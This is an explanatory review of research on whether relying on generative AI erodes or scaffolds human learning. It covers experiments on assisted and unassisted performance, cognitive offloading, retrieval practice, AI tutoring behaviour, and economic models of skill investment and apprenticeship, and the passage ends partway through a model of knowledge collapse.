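# Does reliance on generative AI erode human learning and skill? Hypotheses, evidence and survey measures

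## What it would mean for AI to erode skill, and how that is tested

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that writes text, code and explanations on request. People use it to produce essays, translations, calculations and programs, the same tasks through which students and junior workers have usually acquired their skills. Researchers in education, economics and psychology study whether regular use makes people less able to do such work alone, or more able because the tool can explain and correct at any hour.

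*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) compared how students performed with AI and how they performed later without it. In spring 2025, 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Some could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, and the rest could not. A few had the chatbot write the essay for them, and graders rated those essays far above the essays of students without AI. A week later, all the students took a test on the same subject and wrote a second essay, with no AI or notes. Those who had let the chatbot write for them now did no better than the students who had never had it. They were only a handful of people, 9% of those who used AI, and they had chosen to use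 it that way, so their results illustrate a possibility but do not show how common it is.

The first essay measured *assisted performance*, how well a person does a task while the AI is available. The second essay came from an *unassisted test*, which measures what people have learned or retained because they take it without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), a working paper on how to evaluate AI tools for fact-checking, separates two quantities that are easy to confuse. One is the drop in someone's performance when the tool is taken away, which measures only what the tool contributes at that moment. (Most people multiply more slowly without a calculator, but that doesn't show whether calculators made them worse at multiplication.) The other, which is the one needed to support claims about erosion, is the difference, at a later date and without the tool,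 between people who practised with AI and people who practised in another way.

Much of the published research does not show how well students perform without AI. *The Wrong Test* (2026), a blog essay on how universities measure learning, cites a count from a meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, which pooled 51 studies to estimate ChatGPT's effect on student performance. Nine of those studies let students use ChatGPT in the assessment itself, nine clearly forbade it, and 33 did not report whether students could use it. The pooled gain may therefore reflect the quality of ChatGPT's answers. The Technical University of Munich's *Looking beyond the hype*, a summary of a critical review by Bauer and colleagues, lists other weaknesses in the field, including studies with no control group and studies that rely on students' own reports of how much they learned.

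The erosion hypothesis is that AI does the work through which people learn, so they perform better while they have it but end up less skilled without it. The rival scaffold hypothesis is that AI, like a good tutor, gives learners enough help to manage tasks slightly beyond their ability, so they end up more skilled. In its *Digital Education Outlook*, the OECD (2026) accepts a version of each: AI can support learning when clear teaching principles guide its use, but without such guidance, handing tasks over to it improves performance with no real gain in learning, which is a weaker claim than erosion. The Middlebury experiment also gives some support to both hypotheses, since students with access to AI scored higher on average in the unassisted tests, but those who had it write for them lost that advantage.

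### Three outcomes that "erosion" can name

*Skill loss*, or deskilling, is a decline in an ability that someone already had. A much-discussed example involves clinical rather than generative AI. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI assistance, before and after their centres introduced it. Trattner reports that doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after. Other changes over the same period could also have contributed to the fall.

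Someone can also fail to acquire a skill in the first place, which writers on medical training call never-skilling. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, distinguishes this from deskilling because the capability never forms. He also describes "mis-skilling", in which a clinician absorbs the system's errors into later reasoning. In a programming experiment by Shen and Tamkin, developers who had AI while they learned an unfamiliar library scored worse on a later test of it than developers who had worked without AI. Because they did not know the library beforehand, the lower scores meant that they had learned less, not that they had lost a skill. For trainee doctors, *AI as Teammate* (2026) finds no direct evidence of never-skilling so far. It suggests that the problem could go unnoticed because assessments that assume prior competence test for deterioration, which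 cannot occur in a skill that never formed.

The remaining outcome is a decision about what to learn. A student who drops French because a phone can translate has the same ability as before, but she has stopped investing in it. The polling company Gallup found that just over four in ten US bachelor's students say AI has influenced their choice of major. That figure doesn't distinguish between students put off a subject and students drawn to one, and some may have moved towards subjects that AI made more attractive. A decision not to learn a skill isn't necessarily a mistake either, since the time may be better spent elsewhere if the skill is no longer useful.

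Each outcome needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers can show skill loss by measuring ability before and after AI use, in the same people or comparable ones. They can show that a skill failed to form by comparing learners who had AI with learners who did not. Lower scores among the learners who had AI are often reported as deskilling, but they do not show a loss of skill, because all the learners may have improved. Showing that people choose not to learn requires evidence about their choices, and test scores are of little help.

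### What researchers measure

People's beliefs about whether they need a skill are the easiest data to collect. *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that studies children and media, asked 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 to name the three skills that would matter most in their adult lives. Working well with other people came first with 55%, while 27% chose writing clearly and 21% chose using AI tools effectively. Without an earlier survey that asked the same question, these results cannot show whether chatbots affected the figure for writing.

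*Willingness to learn*, a person's readiness to spend time and effort on acquiring a skill, is more relevant here. Researchers can ask about it directly, for instance whether someone would still take a language course now that AI translates well, but respondents don't have to act on their answers.

They can also observe it in behaviour, such as how long people work, whether they give up on a hard problem, and whether they come back for more practice. Liu and colleagues, in experiments on mathematics and reading that Trattner summarises, found that people persisted less after a brief spell of AI help. Time is harder to interpret. At Middlebury, students with AI spent as long on the task as the others, but they reported that writing took up about 5 percentage points less of that time, and reading and searching for information about 4 points more. Whether that shift is good or bad depends on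 what the writing would have taught them, which time data do not measure.

Of these measures, only scores on an unassisted test capture the skill itself, and they still depend on how the researcher designs the test. For fact-checking, Trattner asks that people take the test without the AI tool or an equivalent, some time after the practice, and on new items, so that it does not merely measure memory of earlier answers. Many experiments test people minutes after removing the AI, so their results are weak evidence of what remains a month later.

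A survey of students' worries measures their beliefs about AI's effects, so it cannot replace a test of their skills. In surveys by the research organisation RAND, reported by Education Week (2026), the share of US middle-school students worried that AI harms their critical thinking rose from 48% in February 2025 to 68% in December. Heather Schwartz, who co-directs the RAND panel, cautioned that believing this does not prove it. The students may be right, but people can misjudge their own learning in either direction. At Middlebury, for example, the students with AI scored better on the test than the others but rated their knowledge no higher.

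### Compared with what?

Every claim that AI helps or harms learning depends on what AI is compared with, which headlines tend to leave out. The same chatbot can produce better results than no help, about the same results as a textbook, and worse results than a human tutor. Learners in every group may know more afterwards than before, including those in the group with the lowest results.

Existing experiments compare AI with very different alternatives. Among those Contractor and Reyes list, one team compared it with active learning in a college physics class, where students work on problems during the lesson, another with note-taking in secondary-school reading tasks, and a third with prewritten hints and human tutors in mathematics. In Contractor and Reyes's own experiment, students without AI could still search the web and had an introductory text to read, which is roughly how people studied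 before chatbots. A finding of "no benefit" means something very different when the alternative is a skilled teacher than when it is ordinary web search.

Trattner recommends two comparison groups, one that practises the skill without AI and one that gets no extra practice. If the AI group later does worse than the group that practised, people learned less with AI than they could have without it. If it does worse even than the group that did not practise, the case for harm is much stronger, although showing that anyone's ability fell requires a measurement from before the experiment. Which comparison matters depends on what AI replaces. The group with no extra practice is the closer comparison for a teenager who has nobody at home to ask for help, while the group that practised without AI is closer for a class whose school cuts its tutoring to pay for software.

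### Randomised experiments and the size of an effect

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can be misleading, because the users chose to use it. They may be struggling, short of time or unusually keen, and any of these could affect their test scores even if AI had no effect. In a *randomised experiment*, chance decides who gets access. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, so researchers can attribute a later gap to the access if it is larger than chance would produce.

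Chance decides only who may use the tool, however, and some people will ignore it, so there are two effects to estimate. Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 200 students so that 100 can use a chatbot while they study and 100 cannot. Of the 100 with access, 70 use it. On a test without AI, the group with access averages 57 points and the other group 50. The effect of being *offered* AI is the difference between the groups, 7 points. If the offer changed nothing for the 30 who ignored it, the 70 users account for the whole difference, and the effect of *using* AI is 7 ÷ 0.7, or 10 points. Comparing the 70 users directly with everyone else could give the wrong answer, because they chose to use the chatbot and may differ from the other students in other ways.

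A head teacher deciding whether to allow chatbots needs to know the effect of offering them, because a school can permit AI but can hardly make every pupil use it. A student deciding whether to use one cares more about the effect of using it, but that estimate applies only to people like those who took up the offer.

Tests differ in length and difficulty, so researchers usually convert points into *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how spread out a group's scores are. If the SD in the example is 25 points, the effect of the offer is 7 ÷ 25 = 0.28 SD and the effect of use is 0.40 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.28 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to above about 61% of it.

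These invented numbers are close to the real ones. On the test right after the study session, Contractor and Reyes found an effect of 7.2 points (0.28 SD) from being offered AI and 10.4 points (0.41 SD) from using it. About 70% of students took up the offer. For scale, they cite a median effect of 0.10 SD across 747 randomised trials of educational programmes, and 0.29 SD for structured human tutoring. The comparison makes the chatbot look somewhat better than it should, because it is easier to raise scores on a five-question quiz about material students have just read than on the standardised tests behind the 0.10 figure. Students with AI access also admitted more often to breaking the quiz rules, and excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the effect to 0.15 SD.

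### How many people use AI, and for what

AI use is now common among students. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025 and found that 95% used AI in some way and 94% had used it for assessed work. Far more had asked it to explain concepts (61%) than had put AI-generated text directly into an assignment (12%, up from 3% two years earlier). In the United States, Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* (2026) found that 57% of college students used AI weekly for coursework and about one in five used it daily.

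AI use is nearly as common among school pupils. According to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026), RAND found that the share of US students from middle school to college who use AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December. In Common Sense Media's spring 2026 survey, 70% of teenagers used it for schoolwork. Of those users, 63% got answers from it and 77% got help without direct answers, so many did both. A quarter used an answer unchanged, which is a form of *delegation*, or having the AI produce the answer or text instead of asking it to explain. The overall rate of use does not distinguish delegation from asking for explanations.

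Employees use AI less, and their use varies more. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in August 2026 that 53% of US employees used it at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. Daily use was 44% in technology and 29% in finance, and ranged from 8% to 17% in seven other industries.

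## Why AI help might weaken or strengthen learning

Research on memory and tutoring gives reasons to expect that delegating a task to AI affects learning quite differently from asking it for an explanation. The argument for harm is that people hand mental work to a tool when the tool makes that easy, and that some of this work was practice that would have taught them something. Because the finished product reads well, they may not notice what they have missed. Most of the evidence predates chatbots, and it is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

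### Handing mental work to a tool

*Cognitive offloading* means handing mental work to an outside aid, for example by writing a shopping list instead of memorising it. It usually makes the task at hand easier but can leave people remembering less afterwards. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) asked 172 students to copy arrangements of 12 pictures from one window on a tablet to another. Only one window was visible at a time, so the students could either memorise several pictures before switching or keep going back to look. For half of them, the window with the original took two seconds to open. The students with instant access looked 3.6 times per arrangement, against 2.3 for the others, and finished sooner (49 seconds against 55, excluding the enforced waits). But on a surprise memory test at the end, they put 5.9 of the 12 pictures in the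 right place, against 7.1 for the students who had to wait.

People look back at information less often and remember more of it when they know they will need it later. In a second experiment, with eight pictures per arrangement, the researchers told half the students that a memory test was coming. Those students looked back less and remembered more, although they still put fewer pictures in the right place with instant access than without it (5.2 against 6.3). In a third experiment, the researchers forced some students to look back as much as possible, and those who knew about the test made up for almost all of the damage. A student who uses a chatbot to learn may therefore lose less than one who only wants to finish. But remembering where pictures go is very different from learning to build an argument, and we can't tell from these experiments how large any effect of AI would be.

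People also tend to offload more than they need to, and even more if an earlier task allowed offloading, according to the studies summarised in *Get the unbalance right*. Those studies link this tendency to low confidence in one's own performance. If the same is true with chatbots, the learners who most need practice would be the most inclined to skip it.

Offloading is not bad in itself. Attention is limited, and a student who doesn't have to format her references has more of it left for her argument. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) distinguishes this kind of incidental work from constructive work, such as drafting arguments and explanations, through which people come to understand the material. The same task can be incidental or constructive, depending on the person's purpose. Translating a French article is incidental for a historian who needs the facts in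 it, but constructive for a student learning French.

### Why the effort matters

The best evidence that people learn from doing the work themselves comes from research on *retrieval practice*, which means recalling something from memory instead of looking at it again. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* describes the standard experiment. Everyone studies the same material and is then randomly assigned either to study it again or to take a test on it. Both groups spend the same amount of time, so the extra practice at recalling explains any difference in their scores on a later test.

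People who practise recalling material usually learn it better than people who restudy it. *Does pre-testing promote better retention than post-testing?* cites a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found an average advantage of 0.50 SD, and another that found 0.40 SD when people had to transfer what they had learned. The effect also appears in classrooms, where it averages 0.50 SD according to *The Use of Retrieval Practice in the Health Professions*.

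Psychologists call a condition that makes learning harder at the time but improves retention a *desirable difficulty*. *Open-Book Versus Closed-Book Tests in University Classes* presents retrieval practice as one of the most prominent examples. The learner has to be able to overcome the difficulty, so an hour stuck on a problem with no progress or correction doesn't qualify. *Examining the Testing Effect in University Teaching* notes that practice tests work better when learners succeed in recalling the answer and get feedback afterwards.

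These studies compare recalling with rereading, so they do not measure the effect of AI. They do suggest that a student loses the benefit of recall when she reads a finished answer without first trying to produce one. They also suggest that asking a chatbot to quiz her would be a good way to use it.

### When fluent answers feel like understanding

People often discover what they don't know by getting stuck. Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness*, worry that fluent AI answers take away this experience. They draw on Alter and colleagues, who found that experiencing difficulty prompts people to think more analytically. Learners who never experience difficulty may stop planning and checking their own work, which Fan and colleagues call metacognitive laziness (metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking). *The Unspoken Crisis of Learning* (2025), a conceptual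 paper, describes constant AI help as leading to dependence and then to an "illusion of learning".

The claim that fluent AI text makes students overrate their understanding is the weakest part of the case that AI harms learning. Fan and colleagues' experiment compared students' motivation, study behaviour and performance, but did not test this claim. The Middlebury students' ratings of their own knowledge showed no sign of such an illusion. If the illusion exists, it makes the other possible harms worse, because students who don't realise what they skipped are less likely to go back and study it.

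### Calculators and satellite navigation

Calculators and satellite navigation are precedents for generative AI, since both took over mental work that people used to do themselves. Grinschgl and colleagues mention research in which people were worse at recognising scenes after using satellite navigation, so an aid can keep people from learning something they would otherwise have picked up. Most drivers don't mind, because they only wanted to arrive. But hardly anyone needs a student's essay for its own sake, and the teacher sets it for what the student will learn by writing it.

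A chatbot can replace more of a pupil's work than a calculator can, so the calculator analogy, though more reassuring, is also flawed. A pupil using a calculator still has to work out what to multiply and whether the answer is plausible, whereas a chatbot can do the whole problem, as well as homework in other subjects. Its mistakes can also be hard to spot without the skill that the user has stopped practising. However, a chatbot can explain long division to a child who is stuck, which an ordinary calculator cannot do.

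### The case for AI as a scaffold

A *scaffold* is help that the tutor withdraws as the learner improves. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, describe how tutors do this with graduated hints and with questions in place of answers. Suppose a pupil adds 1/3 and 1/4 and gets 2/7. A tutor might ask whether 2/7 is bigger than 1/3. It isn't, so the pupil can see that her answer is wrong. If she is still stuck, the tutor suggests rewriting both fractions in twelfths. On the next problem the tutor only asks what the first step is, and on the one after that gives no help.

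A chatbot could supply much of this at any hour. It can explain a step in several ways until one makes sense, and point out an error before the student repeats it in ten more problems. It can also set easier or harder questions, which matters because retrieval practice works best when the student can find the answer. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) suggests having the AI play a beginner whom the student has to teach.

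The scaffold case is therefore consistent with most of the research on effort. On this view, many learners currently face the wrong sort of difficulty, such as a textbook paragraph they cannot follow with nobody around to ask, and AI can remove this obstacle and leave the useful work to them. That depends on the help stopping at the right point.

### Why ordinary chatbots keep helping

Developers train chatbots to be helpful, which usually means answering the question. Neagu and colleagues point out that this conflicts with scaffolding, in which a tutor holds back the answer so that the student reasons towards it.

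*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) classified a chatbot's 14,637 replies to 203 students by how much help each reply gave. The students were taking an introductory AI course at a US university in 2024–25. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o-mini, and its only standing instruction was to be a helpful assistant. It gave a complete solution in 55% of replies, and in another 40% it explained an approach that the student still had to apply. It encouraged students to try for themselves in 2% and gave a hint in 0.3% (43 replies). The software that sorted the replies tended to label full solutions as explanations, so the true share of solutions was probably higher. Current models are far more capable and may respond differently.

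Students in that course who received more direct help did not clearly do worse. After the researchers controlled for earlier grades and how students used the chatbot, the average level of help a student received barely improved predictions of exam scores. But 95% of replies were at the top two levels of help, so there was little variation with which to detect an effect.

Withdrawing help also requires knowing what the learner can now do alone. A human tutor can find out by watching her try. In an ordinary chat, the student asks, gets an answer and leaves, so the same request could come from someone who has never managed the step or someone who has done it twenty times. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tutor that adds support when the learner stalls and reduces it when she uses it. The paper contrasts this with a tutor that simply answers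 and one that keeps asking questions and never relents.

Students can ask an ordinary chatbot for hints, and there are now settings for this. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) announced a version of ChatGPT that asks guiding questions, adjusts to the user's level and sets quizzes. At launch, it worked through written instructions to the ordinary model, and users could switch it off mid-conversation. According to OpenAI's help page *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, users generally still have to select it and can still remove it, and it sometimes gives direct answers. Parents can schedule it for linked teenage accounts and some institutions can require it, but neither control covers every kind of chat. According to Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT’s Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026), the OpenAI team accepts that the standard version can serve as an "answer machine".

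Even a well-designed tutor needs a student who cooperates. Neagu and colleagues used an AI model to score how far students followed the tutor's lead in 9,490 tutoring conversations, on a scale from −1 to +1. Human raters agreed with about 79% of the scores they checked. Average scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 in the datasets that researchers use to evaluate AI tutors, where the student is often simulated. Real students averaged 0.30 and 0.36 with two chatbots instructed to scaffold. The average for a third such chatbot was 0.68, but its dataset consisted of selected examples of effective use. The average was about zero for chatbots without such instructions.

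A student can easily ignore a chatbot's question and demand the answer again, because there is nobody to feel embarrassed in front of. Neagu and colleagues argue that this isn't always bad for learning. A student who has been stuck for hours may need a straight answer, and one who changes the subject may know better than the chatbot what she needs to work on.

### A model of research, writing and delegation

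So the same chatbot can do the student's work or make her own work more productive. Contractor and Reyes include both possibilities in one mathematical model, in which a student divides her effort between research (reading and searching) and writing. She learns from both, and writing also produces the essay, which is better the more she knows. AI can tutor her, so that she learns more from each unit of research, or write the essay for her, so that her own work no longer affects the quality of what she submits.

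A simplified version shows how this plays out. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from data. Call research effort *r*, writing effort *w*, knowledge *K* and essay quality *Q*:

K = a·r + b·w

Q = w + K

payoff = K + Q − (r² + w²)/2

Here *a* and *b* are the knowledge she gains from a unit of research and a unit of writing. The last term subtracts for effort, and the squares mean that each extra unit subtracts more than the one before. She chooses *r* and *w* to maximize the payoff.

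Knowledge counts twice because it also improves the essay, so the payoff equals 2K + w − (r² + w²)/2. An extra unit of research adds 2a to her payoff and subtracts *r*, so she stops at r = 2a. By the same reasoning, she writes until w = 2b + 1. If *a* and *b* are both 1, she does 2 units of research and 3 of writing, which gives her knowledge of 5 and an essay of quality 8.

If AI tutoring raises *a* to 1.5, each unit of research teaches her more, so she increases her research to 3 units. Both changes add to her knowledge, which rises to 1.5 × 3 + 3 = 7.5.

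If AI writes the essay, nothing she does changes *Q*. Knowledge then counts only once and writing has no separate reward, so she chooses r = a and w = b. She still does a little writing, such as taking notes, because it helps her learn.

| | Research effort | Writing effort | Knowledge | Quality of her own essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| AI tutoring, she writes the essay | 3 | 3 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
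| AI writes the essay, no tutoring | 1 | 1 | 2 | none |
| AI tutoring, and AI writes the essay | 1.5 | 1 | 3.25 | none |

A student who uses AI for both tutoring and delegation learns 3.25 units, less than the 5 she would have learned with no AI. Tutoring alone would have added 2.5. But when she delegates, she loses the 3 units she would have learned from producing the essay, and another 1.25 because, with no essay to improve, she does less of the research that tutoring makes more productive. With these numbers, tutoring would have to double the value of research, to a = 2, for a student who delegates to learn as much as she would have without AI.

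She delegates if the AI's essay is good enough. With tutoring, writing the essay herself gives her a payoff of 7.5 + 10.5 − 9 = 9. Delegating gives her 3.25 − 1.625 = 1.625, plus the quality of the AI's essay. She therefore delegates once that quality exceeds about 7.4, even though her own essay would have scored 10.5. Between those two values, delegating leaves her with a worse essay and less knowledge, but the effort it saves outweighs both losses.

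Without tutoring, she would delegate at any quality above 5.5. Good tutoring thus makes delegation less tempting, although a chatbot that explains better will probably write better essays too. If she valued knowledge for its own sake twice as much, the AI's essay would have to reach a quality of 11.6 before she delegated. If she also had something better to do with the time saved, she would delegate at a lower quality. Contractor and Reyes point out that before AI, even a college student who cared only about her grade had to read and write to earn it, and she learned by doing so. Delegation lets her get the grade without that learning, and it is most tempting to students who see little value in the knowledge itself, perhaps because they expect the skill to pay less in future.

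The model assumes that tutoring works, so its results are not evidence that tutoring works. It also covers only one assignment and leaves out forgetting. *Course design in the age of AI* (Davies, 2026) models a whole course, in which students build skill by working on a task, build none by delegating it, and do not look ahead. When students can delegate to AI, the teacher has to redesign the early tasks so that students will do them themselves, and students develop less skill as a result. If AI also makes effort more productive, improvements in AI speed up learning for skilled students and slow it for weaker ones. The gap between them could then widen even if the average effect on learning is near zero.

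### Predictions that separate the hypotheses

Both hypotheses predict better work while people have AI, so the direct way to tell them apart is to test people without it. Changes in how students divide their time may not distinguish them. In the worked example, writing makes up 60% of the student's effort without AI and 50% with it, whether AI tutors her or only writes her essay. Either use could therefore explain the shift from writing to reading at Middlebury. Total effort does differ between the two uses, rising from 5 units to 6 with tutoring and dropping to 2 with delegation.

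The model also predicts that students who delegate will hand in better work than they could produce alone but lose that advantage when the AI is gone, while those who ask for explanations will keep their gains in both tests and unaided essays. The Middlebury results fit this pattern, but students there chose how to use the chatbot. A stronger test would randomly assign students to a version that gives hints or one that gives answers. If both groups then did equally well without AI, withholding answers would matter less than the theory of scaffolding implies.

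Retrieval practice, which means recalling material from memory, slows forgetting, so the timing of the test probably matters. Students who only read AI explanations might do as well as students who practice recall on a test the same day, but worse a month later. If they did as well after a month too, that would count against the idea that explanations replace useful effort.

The picture-copying experiments suggest another test that a college could run cheaply. The college would tell half of a class at the start that the exam will be closed-book and without AI, and tell the other half only at the end. If AI use harms learning because students are not trying to learn, the early warning should remove much of the harm.

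## Why people might stop investing in a skill

Besides having AI write her essays for a course, a student might decide that the subject is no longer worth learning, because AI can do the work she would have learned it for. Economists treat this as an investment decision. Learning takes money, effort and time, and later brings wages, usefulness outside work and pleasure. On this *human-capital* account, people learn a skill when they expect the benefits to outweigh what they put in, so their willingness to learn depends partly on what they think AI will be able to do.

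### How AI changes the return and the cost

AI can lower the return to a skill by replacing the person who has it. A company that used to pay extra for someone who could answer customer emails in German may now use translation software instead.

AI can also raise the return on skill for people who know enough to check its work. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano describes a "supervision threshold". Workers below it do tasks that AI can manage almost alone, such as drafting a standard non-disclosure agreement, so they compete with it. Workers above it can tell when an unusual business needs different contract wording, and with AI they can oversee far more work than before. If he is right, AI reduces the pay for a little skill and increases it for a lot. That could put off beginners who aren't sure they will reach the threshold, especially since it rises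 as AI improves.

AI can also make skills easier to learn. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) cites an experiment by Kestin and colleagues in which Harvard physics students learned more in less time with a purpose-built AI tutor than in an active-learning class. Easier learning makes some skills worth acquiring even if they pay less.

### A worked example: learning Spanish

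Suppose an office worker is deciding how much Spanish to learn. All the figures are invented. Each hour of study costs her £10 in fees and time, and she needs 200 hours for basic Spanish or 1,000 for fluency. Without AI translation, basic Spanish would add £100 a year to her pay for ten years, and fluency would add £1,400 a year. She also values the pleasure of speaking basic Spanish at £2,500 and of speaking it fluently at £4,000. The table adds the extra pay and the value of the pleasure, then subtracts the cost of study, ignoring interest.

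| | Basic Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| No AI translation | 1,000 + 2,500 − 2,000 = £1,500 | 14,000 + 4,000 − 10,000 = £8,000 |
| AI translation cuts the extra pay to £0 (basic) and £400 a year (fluent) | 0 + 2,500 − 2,000 = £500 | 4,000 + 4,000 − 10,000 = −£2,000 |
| The same pay cut, but fluency is worth £9,000 to her for its own sake | 0 + 2,500 − 2,000 = £500 | 4,000 + 9,000 − 10,000 = £3,000 |
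| The same pay cut, but AI tutoring halves the cost of study | 0 + 2,500 − 1,000 = £1,500 | 4,000 + 4,000 − 5,000 = £3,000 |
| Fluent speakers earn £2,000 a year extra by checking AI translations | 0 + 2,500 − 2,000 = £500 | 20,000 + 4,000 − 10,000 = £14,000 |

Without AI translation, her best choice is to become fluent, but once translation software cuts the extra pay for fluency, she does better to stop at the basic level. She learns less Spanish as a result, but gains more by spending the other 800 hours on something else.

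Apart from the extra pay, fluency may be worth far more to her than £4,000 if she has a Spanish-speaking family or wants to read Spanish novels in the original. If it is worth more than £6,500, she carries on, even though the extra pay covers less than half the cost.

Her decision also depends on what she expects to happen over the next ten years. Suppose AI has not yet affected her pay, but she thinks it might as soon as she finishes the course. She will give up on fluency if she thinks the chance of this is above about 72%. People could therefore stop learning a skill because of what they have heard about AI, before it can replace them and even if it never does. Researchers could look for this response in enrolment in language courses and employers' demand for language skills.

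### When scarcity brings learners back

If many people make the same choice, fluent speakers become scarce and employers have to pay them more. In the example, she goes back to studying for fluency once the extra pay exceeds £650 a year. Having fewer learners is therefore not a social problem in itself. If the software translates well enough, it saves people a great deal of study.

But this correction can fail. Training an expert takes years, so higher pay may come too late to prevent a shortage. Some people can't afford training that would be worth having. And pay doesn't reflect benefits to people outside the job. Four recent economic models describe such failures.

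### When juniors can no longer pay with their work

The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms are reluctant to pay for general training because a rival can hire the worker once she is trained. Professional firms recover the cost through the work juniors do. According to Garicano's post, a law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, while she accepts lower pay in return for what she learns. Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model what happens when AI takes over that work.

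In their model, the junior has no money for training and cannot credibly promise to pay later, so the firm stretches the training out and profits from her work in the meantime. Rayo explains in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species* (2026) that AI raises the floor, because the firm no longer needs a junior who is less capable than the software. AI can also raise the ceiling, which is what a fully trained person can produce with it.

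According to the abstract of *Training in the Age of AI*, the outcome depends on the ratio of a fully trained graduate's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If this ratio is above *e* (about 2.718), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below *e*, the firm has less knowledge to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make training unprofitable.

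A stripped-down version shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a fully trained worker produces £100,000 a year, money loses 10% of its value for each year of waiting, and trainees earn nothing. A trainee will leave if using what she already knows is worth more to her than finishing. To keep her, the firm has to teach slowly enough that her output grows by about 10% a year and reaches £100,000 only at the end. Over *T* years of training, the firm's revenue, valued at the start, is:

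revenue = T × £100,000 × e^(−0.1T)

Longer training gives the firm more years of the trainee's work, but she has to start from a lower level. Revenue is highest with ten years of training, when she starts by producing £100,000 ÷ *e*, or about £37,000 a year. If the work AI can do alone is worth less than that, AI makes no difference, because she already starts above its level. If AI can do more, she has to start at the AI's level, which leaves less to teach her.

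| Work AI can do alone (a year) | Output of a trained expert (a year) | Ratio | Length of training | Firm's revenue per trainee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below £37,000 | £100,000 | above 2.72 | 10 years | £368,000 |
| £60,000 | £100,000 | 1.67 | 5.1 years | £306,000 |
| £90,000 | £100,000 | 1.11 | 1.1 years | £95,000 |
| £90,000 | £250,000 | 2.78 | 10 years | £920,000 |

If recruiting and teaching a trainee costs £150,000, the firm stops training in the third case. In the fourth, AI is just as good at junior work, but it also makes experts so productive that training is more profitable than ever.

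The result assumes that juniors can offer firms only their work in return for training. It would no longer hold if they could borrow against their future earnings or commit to lower pay after training. Rayo mentions longer periods of low pay and government grants or loans, but he would prefer that universities bring graduates above the floor before they start work. Subsidies to employers could also help. Garicano cites Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training.

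### When novices learn from weaker mentors

Automation can slow the spread of expertise even if every junior keeps a job, because it can change whom they work for. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models people who spend half their working lives as novices and half as experts. Their skill is *tacit*, meaning nobody can fully write it down. A novice learns it by working beside an expert and becomes exactly as good as that expert. Because each working expert trains more than one novice on average, the best experts' methods spread and the economy grows.

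Training under a top expert raises later income so much that novices would pay for it if they could. But they have no savings and cannot borrow against a skill that no lender can verify or repossess. So the lowest wage they can accept is zero, and even then top experts have more applicants than places. When machines take over some routine tasks, these experts hire fewer novices. The rest find work with less skilled experts, learn less, and later have less skill to pass on.

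Output therefore jumps at first and then grows more slowly. In Ide's numerical illustration, machines are twice as productive as novices, and automation reduces the number of novices each expert needs from 1.7 to 1.2. With these figures, output rises by 68% immediately, but growth per half-career falls from 30% to 10%. After three half-careers the gain is gone, and after four the economy produces 16% less than it would have without the extra automation. Whether people are worse off overall depends on how much weight one gives to later generations.

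The slowdown depends on the assumption that novices learn from the expert they work for. Ide cites some evidence for this from outside AI: Oyer found that economists who entered a weak academic job market started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers for years afterwards. To conclude that experts automate too much, Ide must also assume that novices can't pay experts to take them on. If they could, they would do so whenever the training was worth more than the expert would save by automating.

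The result would reverse if automation saved top experts enough supervision time to run more projects and employ more novices in total. New kinds of work for juniors would have a similar effect. Automating tasks that taught novices nothing does no harm. Ide also raises the possibility that AI could pass on tacit skill, but does not model it. Growth in the basic model comes only from copying the best existing experts, with no new discoveries, so the long-run figures are not a forecast.

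### When private effort feeds shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) is about knowledge that everyone shares. In its model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the case at hand, such as a patient's symptoms. A person who makes the effort to learn gains knowledge of her own case and adds a little to the general knowledge available to everyone. In one of the paper's examples, a software engineer tracks down a rare bug and gets her own system working again. She gains little from explaining the fix on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, though the explanation would help many others.

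In this model, AI advises people on their own cases. They can then make good decisions with less effort, but they also add less to general knowledge, which goes out of date unless people renew it. As general knowledge shrinks, knowing about one's own case becomes less useful, so the next cohort makes even less effort.

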